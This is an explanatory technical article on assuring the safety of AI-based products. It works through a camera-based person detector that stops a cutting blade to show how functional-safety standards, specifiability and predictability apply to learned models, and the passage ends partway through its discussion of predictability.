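# Predictability, controllability and robustness as properties for assuring the safety of AI-based products

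## How product safety is assured, and what learned behaviour changes

Predictability, controllability and robustness, along with specifiability, transparency and changeability, are properties of AI algorithms that affect whether someone can show that a product is acceptably safe before it goes on sale. Engineers have shown this for railway signals, presses and chemical plants for decades, and their methods work best when people have written down everything a product should do and then built exactly that. An AI component is the part of a product whose behaviour comes from an AI algorithm, usually a model trained on data. Most of the difficulty in showing that such a product is safe arises because the model learned its behaviour from training examples, not from a written specification.

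### Hazard, risk and a blade that has to stop

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade or a toxic gas. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a blade behind a locked steel cover is still a hazard but poses little risk. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, gives the example of a washing machine, where the rotating drum and the water are hazards. The hazardous event is the door opening while the drum turns, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. A risk analysis assigns a frequency and a consequence to each hazardous event.

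Manufacturers who sell machines in the European Union have to do this work themselves. According to Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, they must state the intended use, anticipate foreseeable misuse, assess how likely and how severe injuries are, and reduce the risk in a fixed order of priority. KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, sets out that order in *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* The designer removes the hazard if possible. Otherwise, protective equipment has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The manufacturer then tells users about the risk that remains, but cannot use a warning as a substitute for protective equipment.

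For example, a machine might cut panels with a moving blade in a workshop where people and pallets pass close by. The designer cannot remove the blade, and a fence would block the pallets. So the manufacturer mounts a camera over the danger zone, the area in which the blade could injure someone, and feeds its images to a model trained on labelled pictures of workshops with and without people. For each image, the model outputs a score for how likely a person is to be in the zone. When the score passes a threshold, a controller cuts the power and brakes the blade.

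If the model misses a person, the blade keeps moving and that person may lose a hand. A false stop, set off by a coat on a hook, interrupts production and can also reduce safety. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, warns in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that an AI system can place extra demands on the rest of the safety equipment, or put a machine into an abnormal recovery state with its own risk of harm. Operators who must restart a machine twenty times a shift also have a reason to switch the detector off. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but adds false stops.

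Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a conventional system similar to the detector. It has three optical sensors and ordinary software that combines their data into a three-dimensional image and triggers a safe stop when any object enters the zone. Assessors can check that software with proven methods. In *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), DGUV Test, the testing arm of Germany's statutory accident insurers, makes it the first rule to use conventional technology if it can do the task. This workshop needs a trained model because the conventional system would stop every time a pallet entered the zone.

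### How rarely a safety function may fail

Stopping the blade is a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of harm. The general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and the risk assessment determines which level a function needs. For functions that run continuously, or that have to act at least once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates, measured per hour.

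| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For functions that have to act less than once a year, the measure is instead the probability of failing when called on. People walk into the danger zone every day, so the hourly bands apply to the detector. Suppose the blade stop needs SIL 2 and people enter the zone ten times an hour. A model that misses one entry in a thousand would fail dangerously about once every hundred hours. That rate, 10⁻² per hour, is ten thousand times the upper limit of the SIL 2 band.

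Besides a failure rate, each level sets rules for hardware, software, tools and working procedures, and these rules are stricter at higher levels. They are needed because, as Lundteigen points out, calculated failure rates leave out some kinds of failure and rely on uncertain data.

Assurance is broader than conformity assessment or certification. It covers all the analysis, testing, review and monitoring that give people grounds for confidence that a product is safe, often brought together in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. In certification, an outside company checks a product against a stated standard and issues a certificate. For IEC 61508, that company is often exida or one of the German TÜV organisations.

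A certificate applies only under certain conditions, which can be narrow. Lundteigen gives the example of an ABB industrial controller certified by TÜV SÜD. Its safety manual permits one of the programming languages only up to SIL 2 and forbids loops in another when the program performs a safety function. A buyer who ignores the manual can no longer rely on the certificate.

### What the method takes for granted

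The conventional method assumes written requirements, code that an assessor can trace back to them, known failure modes, and a product that does not change after assessment. Lundteigen's text gives the example of a requirement that software shall shut down a reactor on high pressure. Engineers refine the requirement until it names one pressure transmitter, on channel 5 of card 2 in rack 1, and one valve. An assessor can then trace the hazard to these components and back.

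For the detector, the top-level requirement is just as easy to write: stop the blade when a person is in the danger zone. Defining "person" is harder. DGUV Test notes that people look so different from one another that developers cannot fully specify the conditions for a person-detection system in advance. The training images have to take the place of a full definition. Conventional requirements have gaps too. The IET gives the example of a rule that vehicles shall not pass a red light, which doesn't work when the signal is faulty or a police officer waves the traffic through. But an engineer can trace odd behaviour in conventional software back to the requirement that caused it, whereas with a trained model it may be hard even to work out which case is missing.

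Learned behaviour is also harder to trace, for a related reason. IEC 61508 discourages language features that make code hard to verify, so that reviewers can understand what they are checking. Reviewers can still check the program that trains a model, but the detector's behaviour is encoded in a large set of numerical parameters, and no particular group of them corresponds to "stop for a crouching person". The IET repeats an anecdote about a system that was meant to recognise fish but instead recognised the fingers holding them. Similarly, a person detector that responded to high-visibility vests would pass every test in which everyone wore one.

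Conventional practice assumes that hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can estimate, and that all software failures are systematic, caused by mistakes in the design. Mattiuzzo and colleagues argue that this division no longer holds for most machine learning, because the fault can lie in a learned strategy that does not match what the developers wanted. For example, a model can fail to detect a person even when the camera works and the code has no bug.

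Testing alone will not close that gap. To show with 95% confidence that a product has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one machine. Conventional software would need just as much testing if testing were the only evidence, but its developers avoid this by analysing each design step against the one before. Trained models mostly lack this kind of evidence.

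The last assumption is that the product stays the same. Under the EU rules that Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe, a machine must not become riskier during its life than the original assessment accepted. Functional safety standards accordingly require an impact assessment and fresh checks before a changed system goes back into service. The IET observes that this rules out a safety-relevant model that keeps learning while it runs. Freezing the model solves that problem, but the images it receives can still drift away from those in the training set as workers put on winter coats, someone replaces the lamps, or the lens ages.

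Engineers faced a similar problem when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many safety professionals preferred hardwired relays, objecting that software was less transparent, harder to verify and too easy to modify, and that its faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer these objections. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because much of the answer was to restrict safety software until a reviewer could understand it. It is not obvious how to restrict a large neural network in the same way without losing the ability that makes it useful.

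This strain comes with AI models that are too complex to read or that keep changing, not with every AI method. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe an aluminium die-casting plant where a decision tree, a model made of explicit branching rules, checks the sensors for faults and triggers a safe stop. People can read the tree and it does not learn in operation, so recognised methods are enough to assess it.

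Experts disagree on whether the current edition of IEC 61508 allows AI in a safety function. Lundteigen writes that it does not, while DGUV Test says only that it contains no specific requirements for AI. Either way, the detector's manufacturer has no settled route to a SIL claim for the trained part. The next edition should supply part of one. According to the draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, posted as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard will sort algorithms into three technology classes. It will apply to class I as it stands, and to class II with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft offers safety integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the algorithm. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards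 Development*).

### Six properties, and the product around them

Each of the six properties corresponds to something an assessor would want to know about the detector. Some of them predate the current interest in AI. For example, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists predictability of behaviour among the desired qualities of safety software.

| Property | What it means | A question about the detector |
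|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | How far people can write down the required behaviour completely enough to check against it. | Does "person" include someone lying on the floor, or an arm reaching in? |
| Predictability | How reliably someone can say in advance what the system will output, or when it will fail. | In which scenes will it miss people, and how often? |
| Robustness | How well acceptable behaviour survives disturbed or changed inputs, within a stated range. | Does it still work with dust on the lens or low sun through the door? |
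| Transparency | How far the people who need information about the system, its making and its decisions can get it. | Which images trained the model, and why did it stop the blade this morning? |
| Controllability | How far a person or another device can intervene in time to prevent harm. | If the model misses someone, what else can stop the blade? |
| Changeability | How far behaviour can alter after the safety assessment, through learning in use or through updates. | Is the model on the machine today the one the assessor examined? |

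A highly changeable detector is harder to show to be safe, but an update may be the only way to repair a fault found in use.

Predictability, controllability and robustness are mostly properties of the algorithm, while the risk comes from the machine. Even controllability depends on the brake as much as on the model. Suppose a machine's blade needs half a second to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so if the monitored zone begins half a metre from the blade, that person can reach the blade even if the model makes no errors. The IET says that functional safety comes from the whole chain, from sensor to actuator. The draft standard that BSI posted is consistent with this, since manufacturers may apply it to part of a safety function, but it gives no final safety integrity level (SIL) statement for that part.

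A sound product can also contain an algorithm that nobody can fully assess. Mattiuzzo and colleagues compare two driverless transport vehicles that operate in an area without access barriers and use machine learning to improve their navigation. The first uses protective sensors and conventionally programmed speed control to prevent collisions, and they judge it compatible with EU machinery law under certain conditions. The second adjusts its speed with a learned method that nobody can interpret and that continues to learn in operation, and they judge it incompatible.

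They also accept a system very similar to the blade detector. It sounds a warning when a person enters the danger zone of a large machine tool, and it keeps learning in use. They accept it because the machine already has adequate guards and sensors, and the warning system does not intervene in the controls. They set aside the question of how operators might behave once they get used to the warning. DGUV Test addresses this with a rule that AI technology must not suggest a level of safety that does not exist.

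## Specifiability: can the required behaviour be written down?

A system is specifiable if people can write a complete enough specification, which is the set of requirements that state what the system has to do. Specifiability differs from correctness, which means that a product meets its specification, and from validity, which means that the specification describes what people need.

A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, leaves out people in wheelchairs. A detector could satisfy this definition and still let the blade run while a wheelchair user entered the danger zone. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that a system must also cause no unacceptable harm. A blade stop that threw a half-cut panel at a bystander would fail this requirement, even if the system met a valid specification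 for detecting people.

The specification gap is the difference between the behaviour people want and the behaviour they have written down. It exists before anyone trains a model. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes it from a later gap between the written behaviour and what the finished system does.

### Why these tasks go to machine learning

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) observe in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write the specification. If someone could list the rules for recognising a person in an image, a programmer could code them.

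*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows that rules can only partly specify what counts as a pedestrian. Anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden. Anything over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but this rule fails to exclude most pallets, which are shorter than that. A computer also cannot apply the first rule directly to an image, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "person".

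Labelled examples specify behaviour that written requirements cannot fully describe. The *White Paper* concludes that the dataset is part of the specification and should meet the same standards as any written requirement, including correctness, completeness and consistency. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) similarly treats training data as a large, indirect part of the design specification.

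Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set cannot replace a specification. The requirement "stop for a person anywhere in the zone" covers even positions that appear in none of the training images. Both views can be right, because the data specify behaviour at scattered points and the training process determines what happens in between. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboarder for moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data, although no written requirement said that pedestrians must be slow.

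The lack of a specification also removes much of the usual evidence. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods recommended in ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. By that weighting, only about half of the verification and testing methods can still be used without a specification, even if reviewers can understand the implementation.

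### Requirements for the detector

Engineers have already written requirements for a similar device. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a demonstrator that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Its detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it must process ten images a second and locate each person to within 50 centimetres. Its developers followed *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which gives a similar example in which a car must identify the people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away and locate them correctly. SMIRK covers only upright people, which would be inadequate in a workshop, where a fitter may kneel beside the machine.

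Distance and latency are the easiest requirements to write for the blade. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give a formula for how far a robot's protective field must extend. A blade that stays in one place needs only the part that concerns the person:

D ≥ 1.6 × (r + s) + C

Here D is the distance in metres from the blade to the edge of the zone, r is the reaction time and s is the stopping time, both in seconds. The standard ISO 13855 gives the walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. C allows for measurement error and for any part of the body that enters before the sensor registers it. The blade stops in 0.5 seconds. If the camera takes 20 images a second, five images plus processing take about 0.3 seconds, so r is about 0.3. If C is 0.8 metres, the zone must reach about 2.1 metres from the blade.

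The permitted miss rate has to come from the safety target. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives one for a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs as an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the alert to be lost once in a thousand flight hours, and missed signs may account for only part of that allowance. The system takes twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign once enough of them contain a detection. Pai uses this rule to translate the target into a permitted miss rate per image.

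With ten entries an hour, the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows the blade's detector to miss at most one entry in ten million, even if nothing else in the chain fails. If the controller stops the blade when the model detects a person in any of five images, and misses in different images are independent, the model could miss people in 4% of images, since 0.04⁵ is about 10⁻⁷. But a kneeling person half hidden by a pallet looks much the same in all five images. If a miss in one image means a miss in all five, the permitted miss rate per image is also one in ten million. The two rates differ by a factor of 400,000, and which one applies depends on the scenes in which the model misses people.

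SMIRK's developers limited such clusters directly by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image. A limit that can be exceeded in 1% of sequences would be far too loose for the blade.

The table lists possible requirements for the detector. The figures for occlusion (how much of a person is hidden) and lighting are illustrative.

| Aspect | Checkable requirement | What stays open |
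|---|---|---|
| Posture | Detect people standing, walking, bending, kneeling, sitting or lying. | Someone riding a pallet truck or climbing over a stack. |
| Occlusion | Detect anyone with at least 20% of the body visible. | A hand is much less than 20% of a body, but the blade can cut it off. |
| Distance | Detect anyone within 2.1 metres of the blade. | Where a person is when a pallet hides their feet. |
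| Lighting | Work between 200 and 2,000 lux at floor level. | Glare and hard shadows at the same average light level. |
| Latency | Send the stop signal within 0.3 seconds of entry. | When "entry" begins for someone leaning in. |
| Miss rate | Miss no more than one entry in ten million. | How strongly misses cluster in particular scenes. |

These requirements also interact. Six postures, four degrees of occlusion, five lighting conditions and ten positions make 1,200 combinations, without counting differences in clothing. Every row relies on the word "person", so whoever labels the test images has to decide whether a pair of boots under a panel counts as one. The labelling instructions then become the working definition of "person". In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one participant said that data are hard to specify because engineers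 struggle to identify the relevant features and ensure quality in advance.

### Limiting the conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. SMIRK's domain is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with clean sensors, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The workshop's domain might exclude outdoor use and light below 200 lux. These limits remove many of the images that a definition of "person" would have to cover, but they do not define the term. The factory also has new duties as a result, such as replacing lamps and cleaning the lens. How the detector behaves outside the domain is a question of robustness.

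Experts usually write the domain by hand. They can often state a range for each condition, but the conditions affect one another. The lowest acceptable light level, for instance, depends on how much dust is on the lens. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from operating records instead. Each record is a point with one number per condition, which in the workshop might be light level, temperature and the number of people present. Their method has five steps:

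1. Separate the records that belong to the intended domain from any known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records aside, and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
2. Centre a smooth bump on each remaining inside point, with a height of 1 that falls towards 0 with distance. Points in crowded regions get wide bumps, and isolated points get narrow ones.
3. Combine the bumps into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − αₙ(x)). A condition x scores highly if it is very close to one recorded point or fairly close to many.
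4. Shrink the bumps that reach too far, until every known outside point scores below a set maximum.
5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose the score that counts as "inside", so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domains they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside a domain belonged there. But although they had set the permitted share of wrong exclusions at 10%, the method included only 59% of the test conditions that belonged in one part's domain and 46% for the other. The 10% limit holds only for conditions distributed like the records, which did not cover large parts of either domain. Wrongly excluding conditions is safer than wrongly including them, but a machine that would not run in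 half of its legitimate conditions would be hard to sell.

More seriously, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method finds where data are dense, whether or not operation there is safe. If the lens was dusty every Friday during data collection, the derived domain would include dusty lenses. The method also needs conditions that can be measured numerically, so it does little to settle what counts as a person.

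### Stating how often conditions occur

A miss rate means little without the frequency of each permitted condition, which a list of those conditions does not give. Suppose the detector misses 1% of upright people and 30% of kneeling people. If one entrant in a hundred kneels, it misses 1.3% of entrants. In a workshop where a third of entrants kneel, the same detector misses about 11%.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the audit catalogue of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. The catalogue requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. For the detector, the definition would describe the population of entries into the zone, including how often people kneel, carry panels or arrive in groups. An assessor could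 then draw test cases from that population instead of accepting the images the developer had collected.

The population is difficult to know, and the *White Paper* notes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it without knowing its distribution. Schweighofer and colleagues list inadequate domain definitions among the common faults they found in real audits. An average can also hide a rare but dangerous case, so Salay and Czarnecki want higher-risk inputs better represented in the data. An assessor could set a separate limit on how often the detector misses kneeling people.

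### Using human vision as a yardstick

Requirements for perception can also refer to what people can see. Hu and colleagues propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's. They score the size of each change from 0 (invisible or an improvement to the image) to 1. About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, and looked for the score at which human accuracy fell significantly.

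For frost the score was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a model must be at least as accurate on images with frost scores up to 0.84 as on the originals, which a computer can check automatically. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed the equivalent requirement for noise. Its estimated accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and it failed because Hu and colleagues could not rule out a drop with 95% confidence, so the failure is weak evidence that noise harmed the model at all.

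These requirements are relative. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a model passes with 33% accuracy on both the original and altered images, so the detector would still need an absolute limit on misses. The thresholds also depend on the type of image. For a set of low-resolution pictures, the frost threshold was 0.61.

Railways have a more direct use for the yardstick, because EU rules allow developers of driverless trains to compare a new system with an existing one of acceptable safety. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that a human driver can serve as that reference. In German field experiments, people saw a person on the track from 240 metres by day but from less than 60 metres at night. The paper adds 711 measurements of train drivers' reactions in simulators. It also cites accident data suggesting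 that drivers avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility, so matching a human may not be enough.

Comparisons between humans and machines can also mislead because human bias can affect how researchers interpret the results, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows. The workshop also has no human lookout whose record could be used to set the target for the blade.

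### Specifying a limit instead of the task

Sometimes engineers can specify a safe limit even though they cannot specify the task. Rueß and Burton describe this as choosing a set of safe states and requiring that the system's actions never lead out of it. For the blade, a state is safe if nobody can reach the blade before it stops, which depends on distances, speeds and stopping time. Engineers can also apply this rule to any object, so that the system doesn't have to recognise people. Salay and Czarnecki suggest the same substitution for cars, where ordinary software can handle obstacle avoidance by separating objects from empty space, while a trained model looks for pedestrians.

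*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that stops when anything fills more than 0.1% of its stop zone. The limit is easy to write down, but a neural network estimates how full the zone is, so an assessor would still have to examine a learned component. The robot's developers present it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

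Bajrami and colleagues keep the learned part out of the safety function. A laser scanner protects the robot cell, while a camera system records where people walk and recommends a size for the protective field. In one cell, it recommended cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. The researchers say that a camera error cannot make the cell less safe because a safety engineer reviews each recommendation, but this is true only if the engineer would notice a bad one.

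The workshop cannot use such a limit while pallets enter the zone. But if the factory moved the pallet route to three metres from the blade, a rule that stops the blade for any object within 2.1 metres would protect people without the system having to recognise them.

### An assistant with no single intended use

A general-purpose assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and writes code on request is much harder to specify than the detector. Schweighofer and colleagues' approach starts from a defined application domain, which the assistant lacks. Its developer could sample last month's requests, but users keep making new kinds of request. There is also no simple label for a good answer, as there is for an image that contains a person.

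Restricting a model's use solves much of the problem of specifying its behaviour. Suppose the blade machine's manufacturer uses the assistant only to turn fault codes into repair instructions. The codes form a finite list, and a technician can mark each instruction right or wrong. The manufacturer can also set limits that hold for every request, for example by giving the assistant no connection to the blade controller. Specifiability therefore depends on the model's stated use as well as on the model itself.

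### Is the gap specific to AI?

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that many of the difficulties in assuring automated vehicles come from the open environment. Developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, whatever technology they use. Any system operating there needs carefully defined inputs, so this need does not distinguish AI from conventional software. The *White Paper* likewise accepts that every non-mathematical definition is somewhat ambiguous, and the IET's red-light rule shows this ambiguity in an ordinary requirement.

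Nolte and colleagues are right about where the gap comes from, but AI makes it larger and harder to examine. They themselves count the labels, class distribution and coverage of datasets as specific to AI, along with models that engineers cannot read. The *White Paper* adds that the ambiguity is greatest where machine learning performs best, because the concept, such as "human", is furthest from the available data, such as pixels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that standards could require conventional programming for every function that can be fully specified, which would leave machine learning with the functions that cannot.

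Hand-written software and trained models also handle unspecified cases differently. If the specification does not cover an arm reaching under a pallet, a programmer who notices the gap has to choose a rule. A trained model will respond to the arm in some way without anyone having chosen that response.

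## Predictability: can anyone say in advance what the system will do?

Someone may be able to forecast how the detector will respond to an arm reaching under a pallet, even though nobody chose that response. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), lists AI predictability as one aspect of trustworthiness. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the standard's definition as the property that enables stakeholders to make reliable assumptions about the outcome. For the blade, the outcome could be the score for the next image or the number of people the detector misses in a year, and it can be easy to forecast one of these but impossible to forecast the other.

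### Four meanings of "predictable"

The simplest meaning of predictability is determinism. A glossary from the Oregon Legislature defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The detector's network fits this definition once its developers freeze it, provided the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time.

Repeatability means that the same situation, staged again, gives the same result. Even a deterministic network can lack it, because no two camera images are identical. If a fitter walks the same path on Monday and Tuesday, sensor noise alone changes thousands of pixel values. The network's score could be 0.51 on Monday and 0.49 on Tuesday, and with a threshold of 0.5 the blade would stop only on Monday.

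People also use "predictability" to mean forecasting a single output. Determinism helps little with this because the score comes from millions of multiplications and additions. For an unusual scene, such as a fitter half under a panel, the only dependable way to find the score is to run the network on the image.

The last meaning of predictability is that someone can forecast the system's failure rate. Imagine a relay with a random element that makes it ignore one stop signal in ten million, independently each time. Nobody can predict which signal it will ignore, but at ten signals an hour it fails dangerously once per million hours on average, which is the SIL 2 limit. Functional safety engineers already accept hardware that fails in roughly this way.

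| Meaning | Frozen network | Random relay |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | Yes | No |
| Same situation, same result | Usually, but not near the threshold | Almost always |
| Forecast of one output | Unreliable for unusual scenes | Nobody can pick out the failure in advance |
| Forecast of the failure rate | Only from tests, for conditions like those tested | Exact |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases depend on predictability, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs and that engineers understand how the components behave. Conventional software usually meets both conditions, so engineers rarely had a reason to separate them. A neural network with frozen weights meets only the first condition.

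### Knowing where a system fails

Predictability also differs from reliability because failure can be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. A model that always picks a wrong department is as predictable as one that always picks the right one, since anyone can say in advance whether the next answer will be correct.

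They also imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so its owner can avoid most of them by checking a map. Two others fail in patterns that neither road shape nor fog explains in any simple way. Although all six cars succeed equally often, only some of the owners can tell in advance which journeys are likely to fail.

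Zhou and colleagues measure unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster from a chosen family can achieve. With one common error measure, the Brier score, it is:

Q = min E[(p − v)²]

Here v is 1 if the system succeeds in a given case and 0 if it fails, and p is the probability of success that the forecaster stated beforehand. If the system has a 70% chance of success in every case and nothing distinguishes the cases, the best forecast is always 0.7, and Q is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If someone can identify every failure in advance, Q is 0. The choice of family matters because a large computer model may easily detect a pattern that a machine operator cannot see.

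This measure suits safety functions poorly because their failures are rare. If a detector misses one entry in a hundred, a forecaster who always states a 99% chance of success gets an error of about 0.01, which looks excellent, without ever predicting a miss. Such measures mislead easily, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. They define predictability as the chance of correctly anticipating whether the system will be right, and they give a router that picks departments at random a predictability of 0.20. But someone who always bet that this router was wrong would be right 80% of the time.

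More helpfully, they propose using the forecasts to define a safe operating region, the set of conditions in which the expected success rate is high enough and the forecasts are accurate enough. For example, if the detector's misses all happened when a light meter read below 200 lux, the controller could keep the blade still in poor light. No such rule would help if the same number of misses were scattered across ordinary scenes.

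### Scores that mean what they appear to mean

The detector already gives each image a score for how likely a person is to be in the zone, which is something like a forecast. The score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. For example, one in five images with a score of 0.2 should contain a person. Engineers check this by grouping test images by score and counting how many in each group contain a person. If 60 of 1,000 images with scores of about 0.02 contain a person, instead of the expected 20, people are present three times as often as the score implies.

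A calibrated score can still be useless. If 5% of all images contain a person, a model that gives every image a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated and never stops the blade. Calibration can also hold on average but fail in particular scenes. Suppose 1,000 images score 0.02 and exactly 20 contain a person, with 2 of those among 900 images of open floor and 18 among 100 images of stacked pallets. Then 18% of the pallet images contain a person, nine times the 2% predicted.

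Zhou and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited information or modelling ability, and developers can reduce it, for instance by adding images of kneeling fitters to the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains whatever the model learns. If a pallet completely hides a person from a system's only camera, the uncertainty is close to aleatoric, because training cannot make the person visible, although a second camera might.

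One common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and see how far their scores differ. This works less well when the networks share training images, because they can all be confidently wrong about a posture missing from those images. Rueß and Burton propose that an emergency braking system should attach confidence levels to the position and motion of every object, and to whether the object is real. The blade's controller could similarly stop the blade whenever the detector's confidence is low, but this works only if confidence drops in the scenes where the detector is likely to be wrong.

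### A guarantee from 999 recorded entries

Split conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee about how often it will be wrong, even if those scores are badly calibrated. Developers need labelled cases that they kept out of training. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the label y fits the input x badly. For the detector, this can be one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
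2. Calculate the score for each of the n held-out cases, using the true label, and sort the results.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label that fits well enough: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

The true label then belongs to the output set with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the manufacturer records 999 entries by workers and wants to catch 90% of future ones. For each entry, it takes the image in which the model gives "person" the highest probability and computes the score as 1 minus that probability. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the 900th smallest score sets the threshold. If that score is 0.62, the output set includes "person" for any image in which the model gives "person" a probability of at least 0.38, and the controller then stops the blade.

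The guarantee does not depend on how the network works. If the next entry comes from the same population as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list of all the scores. In 900 of those places, it is no larger than the threshold. Each case has to be a separate entry, because 999 consecutive images of one fitter would amount to little more than one case.

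The 90% is an average over all the sets of 999 entries that the manufacturer might have recorded. For any particular set, the true catch rate will usually be between 88% and 92%. A 90% catch rate is also far too low for this detector. To guarantee no more than one miss in ten million with the same formula, the manufacturer would need at least 9,999,999 recorded entries, which would take about 114 years to collect at ten an hour.

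The guarantee also does not apply to each group of workers separately. Suppose 950 of the next 1,000 entries are by upright workers and 50 are by kneeling fitters. If the detector catches 898 of the upright workers and 2 of the fitters, its coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but it misses 96% of the fitters.

The manufacturer can fix this for groups it knows about. It calibrates separately on kneeling fitters and on upright workers, then stops the blade at the lower of the two resulting probabilities. Both groups then reach 90%, but there are more false stops. This does not protect a group that nobody thought to record.

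The guarantee no longer holds when new entries stop resembling the recorded ones. If winter coats lower the model's probability for every worker by 0.2, only people who would have scored at least 0.58 in summer still reach the threshold of 0.38. The catch rate might fall to 70% even though the threshold hasn't changed. The factory would find out only by labelling new entries and counting the misses. Robustness concerns how far the scores move when coats or lamps change.

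### When identical prompts give different answers

Language models, which power general-purpose assistants, are often not even deterministic in use. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers.

An operator can turn off the random draw and always take the most probable fragment. Answers can still differ because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is processing.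 When two fragments are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

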